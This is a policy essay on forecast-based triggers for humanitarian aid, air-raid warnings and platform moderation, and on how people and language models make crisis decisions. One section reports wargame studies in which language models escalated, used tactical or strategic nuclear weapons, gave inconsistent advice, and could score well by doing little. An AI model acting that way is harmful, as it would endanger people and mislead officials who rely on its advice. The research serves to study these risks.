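In Rwanda and El Fasher, officials received a warning and then debated whether to act on it. Some organisations hold that debate in advance. They set a trigger, a value that a measurement or forecast has to pass, and agree what will happen once that value is passed. Almost all of these triggers are for floods, storms, droughts and disease. A few similar arrangements for violence release small sums of aid, warn people to take cover or restrict what people can post online.

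### Aid money released by a forecast

The UN's Central Emergency Response Fund (CERF) is the biggest funder of this kind of aid, which agencies call anticipatory action. The UN's senior humanitarian official in a country first asks the head of OCHA, the UN's humanitarian office, for permission to draw up a framework. UN agencies, the government and aid groups then agree on a trigger, a list of projects, the funding and a way of learning from the result. The head of OCHA approves the package for an initial two years. When a forecast reaches the trigger, the fund pays for the approved projects through what CERF (2024) calls "an automated allocation process".

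The table gives examples of triggers, all from CERF except the one for Kyrgyzstan, which comes from the International Federation of Red Cross and Red Crescent Societies (IFRC).

| Place and hazard | Trigger |
|---|---|
| Bangladesh, floods | River forecast to rise 0.5 m above the official danger level at one gauge, or 0.85 m at another, and to keep rising |
| Fiji, cyclones | Storm forecast to reach Category 4 or 5 within 250 km |
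| Chad, drought (early phases) | At least a 42.5% risk of below-average rain from July to September in a fifth of the target area |
| DR Congo, cholera | Sudden rise in suspected cases over three weeks |
| Kyrgyzstan, heatwaves | More than a 75% probability of an extreme heatwave |

In July 2024 the forecast for the Jamuna river in Bangladesh passed its trigger, and 16 minutes later CERF allocated $6.2m. In October 2025 it released $4m for Cuba in four minutes, five days before Hurricane Melissa struck the island, according to CERF (2025). Jamaica, which had no framework of this kind, also got $4m, but only after the same storm had hit it.

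A trigger can have stages, so that agencies can prepare on a weak forecast and hold back the costlier steps until a stronger one arrives. Anticipation Hub's *Anticipatory Humanitarian Action. Pilot 2020 Monsoon floods in Bangladesh* describes a readiness stage that began when forecasters saw, ten days ahead, a more than 50% chance of a one-in-five-year flood. Money for that stage was paid out on 4 July 2020, and full activation followed a week later, according to the Centre for Disaster Protection's *Anticipatory action for monsoon flooding in Bangladesh*.

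The Red Cross runs a similar scheme for its national societies. IFRC's *Practical Information for National Societies on Forecast-based Financing* (2022) requires each protocol to cover an extreme event that comes once in five years and to reach at least 10,000 people on a budget of at most 500,000 Swiss francs. A committee of specialists checks the trigger before any money is set aside. Writing a protocol takes one to three years.

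People are still involved in an "automatic" response. IFRC reports that in July 2024 a committee of the Bangladesh Red Crescent read the flood forecasts, consulted its partners and then activated its protocol. The committee only had to confirm that the forecast met the agreed condition, not decide whether the risk was high enough to justify the spending. IFRC also says that a protocol with a lead time of more than three days should include a stop mechanism, so that the national society halts the response if the forecast improves and returns any unspent money.

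### How often the triggers fire, and how often wrongly

CERF released money 23 times between 2020 and mid-November 2025, for a total of $147m. The 23 include a payment for floods in South Sudan under a looser arrangement. CERF designs each framework to trigger a payment about once every three to five years. The frameworks beyond the development stage in 2025 were worth about $98m, so it should pay out $20m to $33m in an average year. It paid out $38m in 2025, somewhat more than expected, but a single year is too little to judge by.

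The return period largely determines the trigger value. CERF first chooses how rare a disaster must be before it pays, then looks for the forecast that corresponds to that rarity. It does this partly because it has to keep enough cash in hand. This method is more like the Early Warning Project's list of 30 countries than the decision rule.

Errors are harder to count because CERF's list of payments does not record whether the predicted shock followed each one. If a trigger fires one year in five for a flood that comes one year in five, it raises as many alarms as there are floods, so its precision equals its recall. A trigger like this that caught 60% of the floods would be wrong in 40% of its activations. Mongolia's Red Cross protocol for extreme winter cold fired twice in 2021. That could be bad luck, a changing climate or a trigger set too low, and two activations are too few to show which.

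A single framework is triggered so seldom that engineers rely on back-tests. For the Bangladesh floods, OCHA's Centre for Humanitarian Data back-tested two flood models and used the results to set the thresholds. Back-tests do not always give good results. *Malawi Dry Spell Anticipatory Action Trigger QA review*, by the British Government Actuary's Department (GAD), reports that the predictive part of the trigger could catch most dry spells only at a very high false alarm rate. Past dry spells had not clearly coincided with need either. Malawi is not among the 25 frameworks that CERF listed in November 2025. For a flash flood in Bangladesh in April 2026, the WFP, the UN's food agency, combined river levels with rainfall forecasts to reduce false alarms.

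### Aid that helps even if the alarm is false

IFRC accepts false alarms under what it calls a "no regret" principle, which assumes that communities benefit from the aid even if the disaster doesn't come. The idea is to choose responses that still have some value if the forecast is wrong. Suppose that, after the agency's overheads, a dollar of cash aid is worth $1.50 to a family if it arrives before a flood and 80 cents if there is no flood. The payment is then worth making when the chance of a flood is above 29%. If the aid were worthless without a flood, the threshold would be 67%.

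In the formulas used earlier, a response that does some good even if the forecast is wrong has a lower net cost, and so a lower threshold. One example is moving food into a remote district before the roads close. In May 2025 CERF paid agencies in South Sudan to store supplies before the rains, when transport was cheaper. If people there will need the food anyway, a false alarm costs little more than the storage.

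The name "no regrets" is too strong, however. Under the Philippine Red Cross's flood protocol, small businesses in towns move out of the flood's path, and their owners lose trade needlessly if the river stays low. Money spent on a false alarm is also unavailable for a real emergency, which matters to a fund that expected its 2025 income to be the lowest in a decade. Bond's *Rethinking anticipatory action in conflict situations* (2025) uses the more modest phrase "no/low-regrets" for the approach of the Start Fund, which charities in the Start Network share.

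In conflict, agencies have to check case by case whether an action deserves the "no regret" label. Stocking bandages and mediating between neighbours probably do some good whatever happens. But cash or food can attract looters or reward an armed group that taxes aid, and a list of families at risk is dangerous if an attacker gets hold of it.

### Why violence mostly has no trigger

Aid agencies activated anticipatory action frameworks 146 times worldwide in 2025 and released almost $120m, according to Anticipation Hub's *Anticipatory action reached 9.6 million people in 2025* (2026). Only a small fraction of the 262 frameworks active that year covered conflict.

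The danger of working in war zones does not explain this. ReliefWeb's *Anticipatory action in fragile and conflict-affected settings* (2025) reports that almost 40% of activations in 2024 were in fragile and conflict-affected countries, and that these received two-thirds of the money. Agencies can evidently run triggers in Somalia or Afghanistan, where they use them for drought and floods.

Bond's explanation is that conflict lacks the regular patterns and consistent indicators of natural hazards. Much of this seems right, because a river gauge measures the water that will do the damage, while a conflict model has to infer danger from news articles and old death counts. Gavrilă (2025) reviewed 32 sources on conflict forecasting for a bachelor's thesis, *Machine learning for humanitarian forecasting*, and found that many models lacked transparent validation and were hard to use in operations.

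But poor forecasts cannot be the only obstacle to triggers for conflict, since agencies act on weak forecasts of drought. Seasonal forecasters usually sort past years into thirds, so "below-average" rain has a base rate of about 33%, and Chad's trigger of 42.5% is not far above that. In countries already at war, deaths rise sharply in about one month in five. An agency could write a trigger for such a rise if precision were the only problem.

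The politics are probably at least as important. Governments help to design CERF's frameworks, and Guatemala's drought trigger uses the state's own rainfall forecasts. A government at war would have to agree to a trigger based on its own attacks, and to let foreign agencies into the district it is attacking when the trigger is met. A militia could also stage an attack to set off the trigger, whereas a drought trigger doesn't affect the weather.

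ODI's *Twelve ways to take anticipatory action to scale in conflicts* (2025) adds that tying funds to a single set of national triggers leaves too little flexibility for local situations. This supports setting triggers for smaller areas as much as it supports having no triggers.

### Expert committees and the pilots of 2025 and 2026

Anticipation Hub's *Learning from the Start Ready humanitarian pooled fund* describes how the Start Network's Start Ready fund releases money automatically when a climate hazard passes a threshold. For conflict, the network uses its older Start Fund, where a charity that expects a crisis sends in an alert and a committee of member agencies decides whether to release money, usually within 72 hours. Start Network's *User Guidance Package* (2023) lists more than 50 tools and data sources that charities can use in these alerts, so a machine forecast may inform the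 committee's decision but doesn't bind it.

Committees accept many of these alerts. *Start Fund* (Turnbull, Moriniere and Tozier de la Poterie, 2020) evaluated the 33 alerts that members had raised before a crisis up to early 2019. The fund paid out on 22 of them, including four of the six that concerned conflict. One of the conflict alerts was for the Nigerian elections of February 2019. Charities there had noticed people shutting their shops to travel home and young men carrying goods only for supporters of their own party. World Vision's *Before They Fled* reports that the charity's staff in Lebanon saw families near the border quietly moving inland several weeks before an escalation that official data had not yet picked up.

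Judgement of this kind draws on signs that no dataset contains, but it is slow. Turnbull and her colleagues put the average time from trigger to activation at 11 days, compared with minutes at CERF. Of 209 Start Fund projects, only five, all anticipatory, had begun before the crisis did. Warning of a riot on election day would probably come less than 11 days ahead.

The Danish Refugee Council has gone furthest towards using a forecast threshold to start a response to violence. Its model forecasts how many people conflict will displace in each district three to four months ahead. Anticipation Hub's *Scaling Anticipatory Humanitarian Action for Displacement (AHEAD)* describes a pilot in Akobo, a remote county of South Sudan with recurring clashes between communities. Local peace committees helped to choose the warning signs. In May 2024 the model's output reached the threshold, amid more violent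 incidents, restrictions on movement and the recruitment of children by armed groups. The council responded with talks between the communities and activities to bring them together.

The council says that violence fell, that people were able to stay, and that the pilot saved up to €6.60 for each euro spent and €600,000 in all, which implies spending of about €90,000. The savings figures are the weakest evidence in the account because they depend on how many people would have fled without the talks, and a pilot in one county with no comparison cannot show that. Clashes often die down on their own, and the model may have been wrong. The response was still a good bet. If displacement would have cost €600,000, a 15% chance of preventing it was enough to justify spending €90,000 on the talks.

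The current version uses two triggers, according to Anticipation Hub's *From signals to systems*. An AI-supported model first identifies districts with a forecast of an unusually large rise in displacement. Residents then report signs such as disrupted markets or more activity by armed groups. The model is well suited to showing where to look months ahead, and residents to helping decide when to act. Requiring both signals should also reduce false alarms, although it will miss outbreaks that only one detects.

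The council was still building the system in seven countries and expected further activations in 2026. Carnegie Corporation of New York's *Danish Refugee Council* (2026) records a June 2026 grant that extends it to Nigeria and Colombia. The Start Network is developing pilots in Somalia and South Sudan, and IFRC (2025) reports that the Red Cross has begun to approve protocols for displacement. CERF has no framework for conflict. But in areas of the Democratic Republic of the Congo where cholera is endemic, a shock such as mass displacement can also trigger its cholera framework if it leads the fund to send emergency aid, so fighting can release the money indirectly.

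These systems mostly forecast displacement rather than killing. This makes agreement easier, because an agency can prepare for new arrivals without saying who drove them out. It also limits what the money can achieve, because preparing shelter for people who flee doesn't stop the attacks.

### Air-raid warnings in Syria

Sentry is the best-known system that used software to warn civilians of attacks. Hala Systems, a company founded by two Americans and a Syrian programmer, launched it in August 2016, when Syrian and Russian aircraft were bombing opposition-held towns. Volunteers near air bases entered the type and heading of each plane in a phone app, and sensors picked up the sound of engines. The software compared this information with earlier flights and strikes to estimate where the plane was going and when it would arrive. Warnings went out on Telegram and Facebook, and the software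 could set off sirens directly. People usually had less than ten minutes to take cover.

There was so little time that waiting for a committee to decide would have made the warning useless. The designers also had to warn before they could be sure of an attack, because a plane might turn away or attack a different town. Waiting for a second sighting would have made the warnings more accurate but left people less time to reach a basement.

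False alarms do harm here by teaching people to ignore sirens. If a cautious setting catches 70% of attacks and 80% of residents take cover when the siren sounds, it protects people in 56% of cases. If a more sensitive setting catches 90% of attacks but sounds so often that only 60% take cover, protection falls to 54%. David Van Dijcke, Austin Wright and Mark Polyak studied the movements of 17 million smartphones after air-raid alerts in Ukraine in 2022 and found that people responded less as the war went on. They estimated that civilian casualties would have been about a tenth lower if the early response had lasted. Some of those alerts were correct, so fatigue can come from frequent warnings as well as false ones.

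Hala estimated that Sentry cut casualties by 20 to 30% in areas under heavy bombardment. Some reduction is plausible, since people in basements are safer than people in a market. The size is uncertain because Hala produced the figure itself and depended on governments and donors for money. Casualties per strike also change when residents flee, when pilots switch weapons or targets, and when people get better at sheltering without a siren. A convincing test would compare similar towns with and without the warnings, or compare strikes the system detected with strikes it missed in the same town.

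Even a 5% reduction would probably have justified Sentry, because a false alarm took up only a few minutes of most people's time.

### Emergency measures on social media

Online platforms also change their rules when they expect violence. Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, has a crisis protocol in which staff review conditions in a country and what people are posting, then choose from a set of temporary measures. For example, they can declare a place high-risk and remove calls to bring weapons there. Governments and residents have no vote in these decisions.

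People therefore decide when to start the response, and they do so slowly, but much of what follows is automatic. On 6 January 2021, as a crowd attacked the US Capitol, Facebook said its systems would switch off comments in groups where hate speech or incitement became common. Internal documents disclosed by Frances Haugen, a former employee, indicated that the company had relaxed some emergency measures after the November election and had to bring them back that day. In Britain, riots began on 30 July 2024, the day after the murder of three girls in Southport. Meta declared the country high-risk on 6 August, when most of the rioting was over. Its Oversight Board, which reviews the company's decisions, later called this too late.

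After the Hamas attack of October 2023, Meta lowered the threshold at which its software hid comments. The Wall Street Journal reported that the software normally hid comments it rated at least 80% likely to be hostile, and that Meta lowered this cutoff to 40% for much of the Middle East and then to 25% for the Palestinian territories. If the scores are well calibrated, an 80% cutoff treats wrongly hiding a comment as four times as bad as leaving a hostile one up. A 25% cutoff treats leaving a hostile comment up as three times as bad as wrongly hiding one, a twelvefold change in the relative weight of the two mistakes. Three out of four comments hidden just above the new cutoff would be harmless.

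Meta also lowered the thresholds for removing posts. Its systems took down a video of the aftermath of a strike near al-Shifa hospital in Gaza, and software rejected the user's appeal without human review. Meta restored the video after the Oversight Board took up the case. The board found that the lower thresholds were still in force on 11 December, two months after the 7 October attack.

Little public evidence shows whether such measures prevent violence, though they may if they slow the spread of rumours or calls to gather. But a platform that removes footage of an attack can also deprive residents of a warning and investigators of evidence.

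### Which responses organisations have automated

Most of the responses above do little harm when the alarm is false. A family gets cash it did not strictly need, or spends ten minutes in a basement. None of the triggers sends soldiers or detains anyone, and people can ignore a siren or spend the money as they choose. Each trigger releases a fixed sum, so the organisation knows beforehand the most it can lose.

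The ability to reverse a response matters less than one might expect, because it protects people only if somebody has a duty to use it. Meta could restore any comment it had hidden, yet its emergency thresholds stayed in place for months. Agencies can't recover cash that families have spent, but they don't need to. A warning is also hard to take back. In January 2018 an official in Hawaii sent a false missile alert to phones across the state, and the authorities took 38 minutes to send a correction.

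Sentry also gets feedback more often than many threshold systems do. Its operators could learn within minutes whether a plane had bombed the town they warned, but a drought framework may start a response only once in five years. Such a trigger is acceptable because it can be tested on a long record of past rainfall and old forecasts. Conflict forecasters can test triggers for battle deaths in the same way, but they have no comparable record of displacement in a county like Akobo, so pilots there will have to gather their own results for years.

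Xinjiang is the clearest counterexample, since the authorities there sent to camps most of the people whom the police platform flagged in one week. Officers did not detain everyone it flagged, so the system was not fully automatic, but the harm was severe and the people flagged had no real way to challenge it. The technology did not limit the authorities to mild responses. Aid agencies answer to donors, governments and communities that can object to a harmful trigger, while the Chinese police did not have to answer to the people they detained. Meta's lower cutoff for Palestinian comments is a much milder case of the same problem, because the users it silenced had no part in choosing the 25% cutoff.

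## Experiments with people and AI models as decision-makers

Most warning systems leave the last step to a person. A Red Cross committee confirms the trigger, a police officer acts on the flag, or a minister reads the briefing. A threshold that is correct in theory can still fail if that person misreads the probability, no longer believes the warnings, or approves whatever the machine recommends. Researchers have tested all three weaknesses, mostly outside conflict prevention. They have also run simulated crises in which language models make the decisions instead of people.

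### Numbers or words

In 1961 the US Joint Chiefs of Staff privately gave the planned Bay of Pigs invasion of Cuba about a 30% chance of success. In writing, they told President Kennedy only that the plan had "a fair chance of success". The general who drafted the report meant that the odds were poor, but Kennedy thought they were good. Friedman, Baker and colleagues recount this episode in *Value of Precision*. They also rounded nearly 900,000 geopolitical forecasts to the verbal categories that intelligence analysts use, which made the forecasts less accurate.

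Intelligence agencies have often preferred words to percentages because they fear that a percentage makes a guess look scientific and encourages leaders to act on it. Friedman, Lerner and Zeckhauser (2017) tested this fear in *Behavioral Consequences of Probabilistic Precision* with 407 national security officials, most of them senior US officers on training courses, and about 3,000 members of the public. Participants read fictional proposals, such as a raid to free hostages, and rated on a seven-point scale how strongly they supported acting and how strongly they supported waiting for more information. Half the participants saw the chances described in words, and the rest saw equivalent percentages, such as 65% for "likely".

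When percentages had any effect, they made people more cautious. Among 199 officials at one college, average support for the hostage raid was 5.33 with words and 4.52 with percentages, and support for waiting rose from 3.14 to 4.11. Among 208 officials at another college, who judged three proposals, support for acting fell by only 0.10, which could be due to chance. Among the public, it fell by 0.45.

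Friedman and his colleagues could not tell whether the extra caution came from weighing the risks more carefully or from distrusting numbers. The same caution that keeps soldiers home from a hostage raid could, in conflict prevention, mean that nobody sends a mediator. The proposals also had fairly high chances of success, whereas most forecasts of mass violence are below 10%. A minister may dismiss a 4% forecast unless also told that the response is worthwhile above 3%.

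Words are even worse at such low probabilities. The seven terms in the experiment divide the scale into equal parts, so "remote" covers everything up to 14%, including both India's 7.5% risk of a mass killing and the 0.2% monthly risk of an outbreak in a country with ten years of peace. The official US scale is finer at the bottom, but it still uses "very unlikely" for everything from 5% to 20%. If a ministry's few mediation teams are worth sending only when the risk is above 12%, the minister cannot tell from that phrase whether to send one.

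Agencies that insist on expressing probability in words rather than numbers can at least choose clearer words. In *Improving the communication of uncertainty in climate science and intelligence analysis*, Ho, Budescu and colleagues (2017) built vocabularies from evidence of how people interpret each term. Readers understood these vocabularies better than the official ones used by US and British intelligence and the UN's climate panel.

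People can be less accurate when they have to give their estimates as numbers. In a second experiment, Friedman and colleagues asked participants how likely various statements were to be true, for instance that Russia's economy had grown in 2014. Officials who answered in percentages had Brier scores 14% worse than those who answered in words, because their estimates were too close to 0% and 100%. Converting the words into numbers by another method reduced the gap to 6%. There was no significant gap among the better half of participants.

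An official who overrules a forecast is making their own estimate. Friedman (2025), in *The World is More Uncertain Than You Think*, studied 1,894 national security officials and found widespread overconfidence, which two minutes of training significantly reduced. Ministries could therefore train the people who may override a model as well as those who read its output.

### After a run of false alarms

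The best evidence on false alarms comes from tornado warnings. Kevin Simmons and Daniel Sutter (2009) compared casualties from US tornadoes between 1986 and 2004 and found that, other things equal, tornadoes killed more people in areas where a larger share of warnings had been false. An increase of one standard deviation in that share, roughly a typical difference between areas, went with 12–29% more deaths. They concluded that the weather service could not reduce casualties by accepting more false alarms to catch more tornadoes, or by missing more tornadoes to avoid false alarms, as one would expect if its threshold for issuing warnings was already about right.

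Joseph Trainor and colleagues (2015) surveyed about 800 people by telephone. People were less likely to protect themselves in places where a larger share of warnings had been false, although their impressions of that share were unrelated to the actual figure. By contrast, Kirstin Dow and Susan Cutter (1998) found that false alarms did little to deter coastal residents from leaving before a later hurricane.

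Jared LeClerc and Susan Joslyn (2015) studied the effect of false alarms in the laboratory. Participants decided each night whether to salt a town's roads, with advice from a computer that sometimes gave false alarms. When false alarms were more frequent, participants trusted the advice less and followed it less, but only moderately so, and a slight cut in false alarms made no significant difference. Participants followed the advice more and made better decisions when they were shown the probability of frost. A person who has been told that the chance of frost is 30% has less reason to feel deceived when none occurs.

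These results are fairly encouraging for conflict forecasters. People act on many US tornado warnings even though about three in four are false, which is close to the rate for the best year-ahead conflict warnings in long-peaceful countries. But responding to a tornado warning takes half an hour in a basement, while a false conflict warning can use up a year's mediation budget, so officials may lose patience sooner. The phone data from Ukraine suggest that residents can also tire of correct warnings, so operators have to count every alert, not only the false ones.

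### Trusting the algorithm

Automation bias is the tendency to follow a machine too readily, even when other evidence contradicts it. Its opposite, algorithm aversion, is the tendency to reject advice because it came from a machine. Horowitz and Kahn (2023), in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, measured both in an experiment with 9,000 adults in nine countries. Participants had to identify objects in a security setting with the help of an AI system or a human analyst.

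People with the least experience of AI were slightly averse to the algorithm, while those with a little knowledge tended to over-rely on it. This bias levelled off among the most knowledgeable. Trust also depended on the difficulty of the task and on whether the researchers described the aid as highly competent. A ministry that introduces a forecasting tool with a short, enthusiastic presentation may therefore encourage over-reliance.

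A later experiment compared 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy, with 702 members of the public. Horowitz told Defense One (2026) that the results suggest training against automation bias could be effective, but that the cadets' training is probably not typical of the military.

None of these experiments gave conflict forecasts to diplomats or aid staff and recorded what they decided. The closest is the hostage study, in which members of the public and officials, most of them military officers, rated how strongly they supported a raid. A foreign ministry could run the missing experiment at little cost by giving several hundred desk officers the same country file, with the risk stated in words, as a percentage, or as a percentage next to the action threshold, and comparing the responses they recommend. Friedman and his colleagues detected a shift of 0.8 points with about 200 officials,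 so a few hundred would be enough to find an effect of that size.

### Language models in simulated crises

In *Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making*, Rivera, Mukobi and colleagues (2024) had language models play eight fictional nations over 14 turns. On each turn a nation could send messages and take up to three other actions from a list of 27 that ranged from trade agreements to nuclear attack. The researchers scored de-escalation at −2, business as usual at 0, posturing at 4, non-violent escalation at 12, violence at 28 and a nuclear attack at 60. They ran 150 simulations, ten for each of five models in each of three starting situations (calm, an invasion and a cyberattack).

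All five models escalated at the start, and none de-escalated significantly later. In the calm situation, GPT-3.5's average escalation score rose from 10 to 26. Nuclear attacks made up 0.2% of its actions, or 1.2 per simulation. GPT-4 and Claude 2 never launched a nuclear attack, but a version of GPT-4 without safety training did so in about 7% of its actions. These models date from 2023 and are now mainly of historical interest, but *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) cites similar results from Xu and colleagues for 12 newer models.

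*Human vs. Machine* (Lamparth, Corso and colleagues, 2024) added the comparison with human players that the simulations lacked. The researchers recruited 214 national security experts and divided them into 48 teams to play a game about a fictional US-China crisis near Taiwan, with two rounds and 21 possible actions. GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and GPT-4o then simulated teams playing the same game, 80 times for each set-up. The researchers measured aggressiveness as the number of aggressive actions minus the number of de-escalatory ones.

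GPT-3.5 chose 16 of the 21 actions about as often as the experts did. GPT-4 matched the experts this closely on ten actions and GPT-4o on nine. The remaining differences were systematic. For example, the models were more willing to let an AI weapon pick targets. The simulated players hardly ever disagreed with one another, and describing them all as pacifists or as "aggressive sociopaths" made no significant difference. Instructions sometimes backfired. For example, GPT-3.5 fired on Chinese vessels more often when the briefing listed the president's priorities, which included avoiding escalation.

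Some teams of experts learned that the AI weapon was highly accurate and others that it was not, but their choices did not differ significantly. With only 48 teams, the researchers could have missed a moderate effect. Still, the result is a reason not to assume that officials will adjust their decisions once they know a system's precision.

Payne (2026), in *AI Arms and Influence*, studied longer contests between newer models. GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash played the leaders of two fictional nuclear powers in 21 games totalling 329 turns. Each pair of models met six times, and each model played itself once. On every turn, both sides chose at the same time from 30 options. The models saw descriptions of the options but not the scores Payne gave them, which ranged from −95 for complete surrender to 1,000 for all-out nuclear war. The game occasionally replaced a move with a more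 extreme one to imitate accidents.

At least one side used tactical nuclear weapons in 95% of the games. No model chose any of the eight available concessions, even when losing. After a nuclear threat or attack, the opponent de-escalated only a quarter of the time. Three moves amounted to all-out nuclear war. In two of them, GPT-5.2 had chosen a lesser but still extreme action, which the accident rule escalated. Gemini chose the third deliberately.

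Deadlines seemed to change GPT-5.2's play sharply. It used tactical nuclear weapons in one of six appearances without a deadline and in all eight with one, counting both sides when it played itself. It won none of its four games against other models without a deadline and six of its eight games with one. Claude won all six of its games without a deadline and two of six with one.

Payne interprets this as an effect of time pressure, but concedes that he cannot fully separate the effect of the deadlines from that of the scenarios. The games with deadlines also included a threat to the regime's survival and the fear of a first strike, either of which could push a player to escalate even without a deadline. A cleaner test would run the same scenario with and without a deadline.

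After GPT-5.2 had held back for many turns, its opponents often predicted more restraint just before it struck. Conflict forecasters face the same difficulty predicting violence in countries with long records of peace.

In *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark*, Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues (2026) used single questions instead of long games, which let them repeat each question many times. Experts wrote 151 scenarios, and eight models gave about 380,000 answers. In the 76 crisis scenarios, models advised a nuclear-armed state whether to do nothing, threaten or use conventional force, or threaten or use nuclear weapons. Models chose one of the two nuclear options in 8% to 23% of answers. Nearly all of these were threats, and no model chose nuclear use in 2% or more of its answers.

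That is far less than in Payne's games. One reason is that his models faced an opponent who provoked them. Another is that they made many decisions in each game. If a model used nuclear weapons in 2% of its decisions, and each decision were independent, it would use them at least once in a third of games lasting 20 turns.

### Small changes in the question

Jensen's team also asked each single question five times with the options in random order, and the models often changed their advice. In the crisis scenarios, all five answers agreed only 43% of the time, and in 24% of cases a model recommended a nuclear option in some runs and a non-nuclear one in others. Gemini was the most consistent model but also chose nuclear use most often.

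Language models give inconsistent advice even when they answer in their own words instead of choosing from fixed options. Shrivastava, Hullman and Lamparth (2024) tested five models this way in *Measuring Free-Form Decision-Making Inconsistency of Language Models in Military Crisis Simulations*. They scored pairs of answers from 0 (identical) to about 1 (unrelated), and treated anything above 0.25 as a real difference in meaning. Answers to the same prompt usually differed by more than that. One GPT-4 answer advised withdrawing a damaged destroyer for repairs, while another advised spending $200m on automated defences. Even with the randomness setting at zero, rewording the prompt without changing its meaning produced different advice.

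Elbaum and Panter (2025) reply that users can control these tendencies. In *Managing Escalation in Off-the-Shelf Large Language Models*, they repeated the calm version of Rivera's game ten times per variant with Mistral-7B, a small model with little safety training. They lowered the randomness setting (the "temperature") or added fewer than 50 words to the prompt, such as a request to think about de-escalation first. They conclude that calls to restrict language models in national security are premature.

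| What changed | Study | Result |
|---|---|---|
| The state receiving advice | Jensen and colleagues | Nuclear options in 10% of answers for the US, 31% for North Korea |
| Added sentences about a threat to survival and a strategic nuclear strike | Jensen and colleagues | Nuclear options up 8.3 points for DeepSeek, 4.2 for GPT and 4.1 for GLM, no significant change for five others |
| Randomness cut almost to zero | Elbaum and Panter | Average escalation score down 48% |
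| Request to think about de-escalation | Elbaum and Panter | Average escalation score down 57% |
| A story with a deadline | Payne | GPT-5.2's median highest move up from 175 to 900 |

Elbaum and Panter's results weaken the claim that language models inevitably escalate. But if 50 words in a prompt can halve the escalation score, the person who writes the prompt strongly influences the decision, and a different 50 words might raise the score. Their score also measures only escalation, and they acknowledge that it doesn't show whether the nations achieved their aims. A model that had learned to do as little as possible would score well, but would leave people unprotected if officials used it to decide whether to act to prevent violence.

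Random variation also makes the threshold for action depend on how an official queries the model. Suppose a model recommends sending troops in 30% of runs on the same file. An official who asks five times and follows the majority would send troops 16% of the time, while one who asks five times and acts on any yes would send them 83% of the time. An official who wanted troops sent could keep asking until they got a yes.

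### What carries over to riots and atrocities

Escalation rates from these games don't carry over to decisions about collective violence. The players were states, usually with nuclear weapons, and their options were mostly threats and attacks. An official facing a possible riot has to choose between mediators, patrols, a curfew and doing nothing, and doing too little is as likely to be dangerous as doing too much. Simulated attacks also have no real consequences, and a game with a winner may encourage moves that a real crisis would not. The models played leaders, and nobody asked them to weigh the harm from false alarms and missed outbreaks.

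Researchers also cannot say that the answers were wrong. Jensen's team had no expert answers to compare them with, and different advice for different states may be sensible, since some governments openly threaten early nuclear use. Models also change within months, and developers have already replaced many of those tested, so GPT-5.2's escalation rate is weak evidence of how its successor would behave.

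The instability matters more, because it would affect any decision a model makes. A 4% threshold is useful only if two districts with the same risk get the same answer. Small errors also add up over repeated decisions. If a system reviews a district every week and wrongly orders a curfew 1% of the time, the district has a 41% chance of at least one needless curfew within a year.

People are inconsistent too, and nobody gave human experts the same nuclear questions five times, so there is good reason to test officials in the same way. But if twenty ministries used one model, it could make the same mistake in all of them, whereas twenty officials make partly different mistakes. A software update could also change every ministry's threshold overnight without anyone deciding to change it.

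The safest arrangement is to keep the threshold for acting outside the model. A language model can summarise reports, or even estimate a probability if its forecasts prove accurate enough. A fixed rule then compares that probability with the threshold, so the same estimate always leads to the same result. Averaging many runs would remove most of the random variation in the estimate, but not a bias that appears in every run. Operators can look for such a bias by changing the name of the government or ethnic group in a file and leaving the facts alone. If the estimated risk changes, they should find out whether the names carry real information about the danger or the model treats one group's violence as more normal than another's.

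### Is human approval a real check?

Governments often promise that a person must approve whatever a machine recommends. In March 2003, a US Patriot battery in Iraq shot down a British Tornado jet, killing both crew members. The system had mistaken the jet for an incoming missile, and the battery's crew had about a minute to decide. According to the British inquiry, Patriot crews were trained to react fast and trust the system. In *AI Safety and Automation Bias*, Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita (2024) examine army and navy air defence, as well as accidents involving Teslas and airliners, and warn that automation bias can lead knowledgeable users into obvious errors.

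People do sometimes overrule the machine. In September 1983 a Soviet satellite system indicated that five American missiles were on their way. Stanislav Petrov, the officer on duty, reported it as a false alarm. He also had only minutes to decide, but he had his own reasons to doubt the warning. A real first strike would have involved far more missiles, and ground radar showed nothing.

These cases suggest that a person's approval is useful when that person has information the machine lacks. Michelle Vaccaro, Abdullah Almaatouq and Thomas Malone (2024) found a similar pattern when they pooled 106 experiments on people working with AI. On average, the combination did worse than the better of the two alone, and the losses were concentrated in tasks where people made decisions. The combination usually did better than either alone when people were better than the AI at the task, but adding a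 person usually made the results worse when the AI was better.

Suppose a system flags 100 districts, and violence will occur in 20 of them. A reviewer checks every file against local reports and rejects 60% of the false alarms and, by mistake, 10% of the correct warnings. Officials then respond in 50 districts, 18 of them correctly, so precision rises from 20% to 36%. If the reviewer has time for only a quarter of the files and approves the rest unread, the signatures on the approved files look the same, but precision is 22%, barely above the 20% without a reviewer.

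Reviewers often have little time for each case. In one week, the Xinjiang police platform flagged 24,412 people. Spending ten minutes on each, which is very little for a decision that could send someone to a camp, would have taken about 4,070 hours, or a full week's work for about a hundred officers.

Which mistakes reviewers let through depends on which ones their superiors would blame them for. A police officer who rejects a flag before a riot will have to explain why, while one who approves a needless detention usually won't. Foreign ministry officials tend to face the opposite pressure, because they face no consequences for hesitating over a warning, as Ferguson told British MPs about El Fasher. Human approval may therefore do little to stop needless detentions, and may block mediation that a threshold would have justified. Requiring a written reason for departing from the threshold in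 either direction would make both mistakes easier to see.

Better procedures can strengthen the check. In an experiment with 199 people, Zana Buçinca, Maja Malaya and Krzysztof Gajos (2021) reduced over-reliance with designs that made people think before accepting an AI's suggestion, such as by deciding for themselves first. Participants liked the most effective designs least, so managers should expect complaints. Supervisors can also add known false alarms to the queue, much as airports insert images of weapons into baggage scans, and count how many the reviewers catch. If reviewers approve nearly all of these false alarms, the approval step isn't protecting anyone. Detention needs a higher standard, because by the time these counts reveal poor review, someone may already have been wrongly detained. The reviewer should have evidence about that person from a source other than the score, enough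 time to read it, and the authority to refuse.

When a response has to start within minutes, as with Sentry's air-raid sirens, no procedure makes human approval meaningful. People have to check the system beforehand, by testing the trigger, limiting what it can set off and deciding who can switch it off.

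## What the law requires and what may be delegated

The law already sets some thresholds for acting on a danger. Judges and treaty drafters express them in words such as "serious risk" and "imminent", and the wording generally gets stricter as the response gets harsher. None of these thresholds is a percentage, so an official with a forecast has to work out whether its probability can meet them. Whether a machine may then make the decision is a separate legal question, and the law on it is newer and has more gaps.

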